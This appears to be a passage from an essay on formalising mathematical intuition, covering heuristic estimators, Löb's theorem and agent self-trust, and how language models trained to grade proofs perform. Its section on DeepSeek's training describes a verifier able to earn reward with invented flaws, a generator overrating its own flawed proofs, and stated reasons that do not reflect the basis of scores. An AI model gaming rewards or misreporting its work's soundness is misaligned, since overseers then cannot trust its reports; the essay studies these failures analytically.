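Logical induction learns which predictions succeed, but it does not explain why the argument about twin primes is a good one. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, including Christiano, Neyman and Xu, set out to formalise such arguments.

A proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or refutation. A *heuristic estimator* takes a quantity X and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess. It needs a set because a later argument may change the conclusion. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to have six properties:

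- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so the estimate of X + Y is the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments one adds.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or rearranging arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

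The fourth and sixth properties are still informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think" precisely enough. They also conflict with some simple designs. Suppose the estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove more about them. The midpoint for AB is 1/2, although 1/4 would be a sensible guess. The midpoints for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2. Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so their estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

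They did not require each valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, although that would be an attractive property. The twin prime calculation shows why this requirement would be too strong. Allowing for even numbers moves the estimate from 6,247 to 12,494, much further from the actual 8,169, and only the later corrections bring it back. So someone who chose which arguments to supply could push a good estimator towards a bad answer, much as Q misled cousin_it's agent with a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is to find an estimator that recognises intuitively valid arguments without accepting spurious ones.

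An earlier forum proposal, *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, weighs proofs of a sentence against proofs of its negation. In the simplest version, the probability of φ is the chance that a random string of bits codes a proof of φ, divided by the chance that it codes a proof of either φ or ¬φ. Short proofs therefore count most, and even an inconsistent system gives usable probabilities. The proposal then counts evidence that φ is probable as weaker evidence for φ itself. But in a consistent system, the simplest version assigns every theorem probability 1 and gives no guidance on open questions, where mathematicians most need heuristic arguments.

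Löb's theorem does not obviously rule out an estimator that trusts itself. Its proof relies on D2, which says that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, so is ψ. Combining estimates in this way can weaken them: if φ → ψ and φ each have probability 0.9, ψ may have a probability of only 0.8. A high estimate is also open to revision, so trusting it does not require keeping it regardless of later discoveries. But this removes only one reason to think that self-trust is impossible. Without a working estimator, nobody can check how much confidence it would have in its own estimates.

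### Agents that maximise expected value

One's degree of belief in one's own reliability should also affect how one acts. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They add positive results for agents that maximise expected value. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when it can.

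Demski and his co-authors study two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), for which Wei Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" component. In the later version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, specifying an action for every situation it might face. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same value. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

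Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying, because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and has no later self to trust. The theorem also conflicts with what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

Under UDT 1.0, an agent chooses its action separately in each situation, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and must choose again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red, red is worth $4 on average and green $2. It may settle on red even though green both times would be better, which would give it a reason to change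 how it makes decisions.

The main theorem gives conditions under which a UDT 1.0 agent has no such reason. It considers an action that would force one particular later choice, and compares this with leaving the choice to the later self. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Forcing the later choice is worth exactly as much as acting the same way outwardly and making that later choice anyway.
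2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later choice.
3. The agent expects at least as much value if its later self picks its part of the best combination, even though it does not know what that part is.
4. The agent is certain that its later self will pick in this way.
5. So it expects to do at least as well without forcing anything.

The first step assumes a stricter form of fairness. The theorem also assumes that a self-modification changes only one later choice and cannot trigger further modifications. Step 4 assumes both that the agent knows its later self will use the UDT 1.0 rule and that applying this rule to the later decision alone gives the same choice as working out the best combination. The second assumption excludes cases like the two buttons.

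Step 3 depends on an assumption that Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent need not know which action its later self will choose, but it must value that action at least as highly as it would if it knew. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The assumption largely replaces the reflection principle that an agent relying on proofs would use. Löb's theorem does not forbid it, but the agent's trust in its later choices comes largely from assuming that it already judges them well.

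The theorem also requires expectations about expectations, so the agent's probabilities must be able to refer to themselves. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 result for this, but note that no practical program could do so. Logical induction is computable, but its early beliefs can be almost anything, and UDT depends on what the agent would have wanted to commit to given those early beliefs. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use its later reasoning whenever that helps it, but have not found conditions that guarantee this.

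Another problem is that the agent would need probabilities for complete descriptions of its own future beliefs, which are too long for a logical inductor. On any day, the inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a list of all those probabilities is longer than any of the sentences. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified version, Bayesian Logical Induction, that also assigns probabilities to these longer sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a version of UDT 1.0 would work with it under further conditions, such as requiring the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values, but they have not proved a theorem about trust for such an agent.

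## Do programs trained on mathematics have the faculty?

Nobody has yet built a heuristic estimator with all the properties that Christiano and colleagues want. But companies have trained large language models to judge mathematical arguments, without anyone writing down rules for judging them.

A program trained on mathematics may produce correct mathematics without being able to tell which of its own arguments hold. Even if it can tell, its judgements may be as hard to explain as a mathematician's, and people will have formalised mathematical intuition only if they understand how the program makes them.

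### Producing correct mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. This access did not obviously help an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of the others. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, so a high score shows that the model's answers were right but not that its reasoning was.

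Open problems that require a proof also test the reasoning. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives an average computing time of about three hours per result. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), roughly 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. The rest depend on written arguments that no proof checker has confirmed.

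OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

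Even when a result has a Lean proof, people have to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out that, for one manuscript in the October collection, the Lean version omits a condition that the written theorem requires.

The October manuscripts are weak evidence of the model's own confidence. According to thezvi, the standard prompt told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution, even if the problem was open. Those instructions could produce confident writing whether or not the argument works.

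### Training a program to grade proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs. Training usually rewards a model for correct final answers, which it can reach through faulty reasoning. Models trained this way often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The procedure was as follows.

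1. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, and an existing model wrote proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one.
2. They trained a *verifier* on these scores. It reads a problem and a proof, without a model solution, then lists the flaws it finds and gives a score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.
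3. This reward ignores the list of flaws, so the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing a flaw. Experts therefore graded some of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*. It checks whether the flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became the old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade.
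4. The researchers then trained a *generator* to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward.
5. Finally, they made the generator grade each of its own proofs in the same format as the verifier.

The last step was necessary because a generator that had to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could, however, use criticism from outside.

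In the new scheme, the proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. The self-assessment gets full marks only if its score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of its reasons. A generator can therefore receive 0.24 for a worthless proof if it rates the proof accurately, but it receives nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. Accurate self-assessment always increases the reward, but a correct proof increases it much more, so the best strategy is to find and repair the flaws before answering.

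As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. At first experts labelled these with the verifier's help, but the researchers later automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. If it confirmed enough of the harshest analyses, the proof got the score they gave. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof got a score of 1. Otherwise the researchers discarded the proof or sent it to experts. They used no human labels in the last two rounds of training.

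This resembles Fallenstein's chain of thesis advisors, except that it begins with the experts' scores. The rule for awarding a 1 is risky because if every analysis misses an error in a proof, the procedure labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

### How good are the verdicts?

The best independent evidence comes from human experts, who marked the final model's proofs for three recent contests. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six at a Chinese olympiad, and 11 of 12 in the Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, while the best human participant scored 90.

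The model selected these proofs using its own checks. For each problem it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues report that every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64, and that for the problems it did not fully solve, the model typically identified real flaws in its own proofs.

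This is impressive, but only four of the 24 problems remained without a full solution, which leaves very few cases for testing whether the model detects its own failures. Shao and colleagues do not report the share of *flawed* proofs that pass all 64 checks, which is needed to judge how reliable a pass is. They write that the automated labels agreed well with the experts, but give no percentage for this either. Some of their other results use the model's own verifier as the judge. For instance, when the generator used its own scores to pick the best of 32 attempts, the verifier rated its choice well above the average attempt. But the generator had learned from the verifier, so their agreement does not show that either is right.

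A score of 1 is not a probability either. A grader is *calibrated* if, among the proofs to which it assigns a 90% probability of being correct, about 90% are correct. One could turn the share of checks a proof passes into a probability, but only after comparing such shares with reliable verdicts on many proofs.

Repeating a check helps only to the extent that the checks fail independently. If each check has a one in ten chance of catching a certain error, 64 independent checks will all miss it about once in 850 times. If the model cannot detect that kind of error, all 64 will miss it every time.

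In research mathematics, AI reviewers sometimes seem to miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript by Q. Tang on a conjecture from 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it, but a checking program called OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the proof.

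OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which the company's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived correction. These are selected case studies, so they do not give an error rate. The October release does not give one either. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (about 2%) almost at once, but nobody could have read them all in that time, and some of the revisions were minor.

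*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open-source models, notes that models also tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols. Mathematicians make this distinction constantly, and the modules in Viteri and DeDeo's networks help explain it.

Programs can nevertheless find mistakes that specialists have overlooked. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote formal versions of theorems from 50 papers in a leading mathematics journal. After people had reviewed these versions, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found errors in the ones for 11 papers. In 7 other papers, they found that the published theorem was false because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers checked these findings by hand.

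### When does checking one's own work help?

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that a program that checks its own arguments, and tries again when it rejects one, is guaranteed to improve if its checking errors stay within suitable bounds.

A simplified case shows why there has to be a bound. Suppose that a program solves a problem correctly with probability p. Its checker wrongly rejects a correct solution with probability a and wrongly accepts an incorrect one with probability b. The program keeps trying until the checker accepts a solution, and each attempt is independent of the last. The probability that the accepted solution is correct is then

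p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b)

This is greater than p exactly when a + b is less than 1, that is, when the checker accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. With p = 0.6, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the accepted solution is correct about 82% of the time. If b rises to 0.95, the figure falls to just under 59%, which is worse than the 60% the program would get by keeping its first attempt. A checker that accepts everything has a = 0 and b = 1 and changes nothing. DeepSeek's generator accepted nearly everything before it learned to grade itself.

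The requirement is weaker than the proof of soundness that Löb's theorem rules out, and the checker may be wrong quite often. But running the same checker again cannot show whether a + b is below 1, so somebody has to compare its results with answers obtained in another way.

Yu and colleagues tested the idea on tasks where such answers are easy to get. They trained tiny transformers, the same general kind of network as large language models but with only a few million adjustable numbers, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Checking helped both during and after training, and the tiny networks did about as well as large language models on these tasks.

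Reinforcement learning made the networks check themselves more often and improved their results on problems like those in training. But Yu and colleagues found that it mainly tuned shallow statistical patterns and did not really reduce the checking errors. A program that visibly rechecks its work more often may therefore be no better at judging whether that work is correct.

For research mathematics, Lean could provide the outside comparison. A model could estimate how likely each of a set of written proofs is to be correct before anyone tries to formalise them. Researchers could then check those estimates against the completed Lean proofs and the errors found during formalisation. The comparison would cover only the proofs that someone had formalised or refuted.

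Even a well-calibrated grader would not quite have the self-trust that mathematicians have, because it judges only finished proofs. To come closer, it would need to predict accurately how many of its future verdicts will be right.

### What can one learn from inside the program?

The engineers who train a network have its complete code and can inspect every number in it. The code and numbers do not explain how the network recognises a bad step, for much the same reason that an exact simulation of a mathematician's brain would not explain mathematical ability.

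The verifier's written analysis lists flaws to justify its score, but DeepSeek's results are a reason not to take that list as an explanation of how it reached the score. When the researchers began to reward accurate lists of flaws, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's scores became no more accurate. The verifier had therefore been scoring proofs just as accurately when more of its stated reasons were wrong, so those reasons cannot have been the whole basis for its scores. Similarly, people sometimes sense that an argument is wrong and then point to the wrong line.

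Researchers can also look for the judgement in the network itself. One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether a step is valid. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, though the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the relevant activity and checking whether the network's verdict changes. A change would locate the judgement but would not explain how the network distinguishes valid steps from invalid ones.

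A real explanation would let someone predict which unfamiliar proofs the program will misjudge. Yu and colleagues' finding about shallow patterns helps a little, because it suggests that the networks may check badly on problems unlike those in training. But it concerns multiplication and Sudoku in tiny networks, and does not explain how a large model comes to flag a lemma in a research paper as suspicious.

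### Intuition or imitation?

A trained grader seems to meet Turing's definition of intuition, which requires that a judgement not result from conscious reasoning. Training changes the network's weights, and afterwards the network accepts some steps and rejects others without applying any rule that a person gave it. The verifier writes out its analysis but, like a human referee, does not justify each line with another.

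Taken literally, though, the definition is too broad, because it includes even a pocket calculator, which does no conscious reasoning. A better test is whether the grader's judgements depend on the argument's validity or only on what people tend to say about arguments of that kind.

DeepSeek's method is some evidence for the second view. Training first rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores, so if all the experts had overlooked the same error, the verifier would have learned to overlook it too. This does not settle the question, because students also learn from their teachers' marks, and we don't conclude that professional mathematicians are only imitating their teachers.

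The search for mistakes in the *Annals* theorems is evidence against the idea that programs merely repeat human verdicts, since people had already reviewed those statements and missed the mistakes. But programs may still be imitating people in a weaker sense. Any specialist can see that an assumption is missing once a program has pointed it out, so the program may only have applied familiar checks more thoroughly than the reviewers did, without any judgement beyond those checks.

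Cases where experts were wrong would be more informative. Testers could use papers that referees accepted and whose fatal errors were discovered only after the program's training had ended. A program that imitates referees should accept most of these papers. Deliberately inserted errors are less suitable because, as *K2-Horizon* notes, they can be unlike any that would arise in practice.

Valid but misleading proofs would test more than error-finding, and the example of cousin_it's agent suggests how to pair them with similar proofs that aren't misleading. That agent takes action 1 and gets 5 because of a valid proof, although any other action would have brought 10. If any other action brought 3 instead, the proof would still work almost line for line, because it never uses that part of the world's code, but the agent would be right to act on it. A good judge should call both proofs valid,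 warn the agent against acting on the first and approve acting on the second, whereas a grader that judges proofs by their appearance would treat them alike.

The agent has been described online since 2012, so a program might pass this test from memory. Testers would need fresh pairs in unfamiliar settings, including some like the world whose payments depend on whether PA is consistent. In those settings, the program would also have to trust PA in order to see what is wrong with using the proof.
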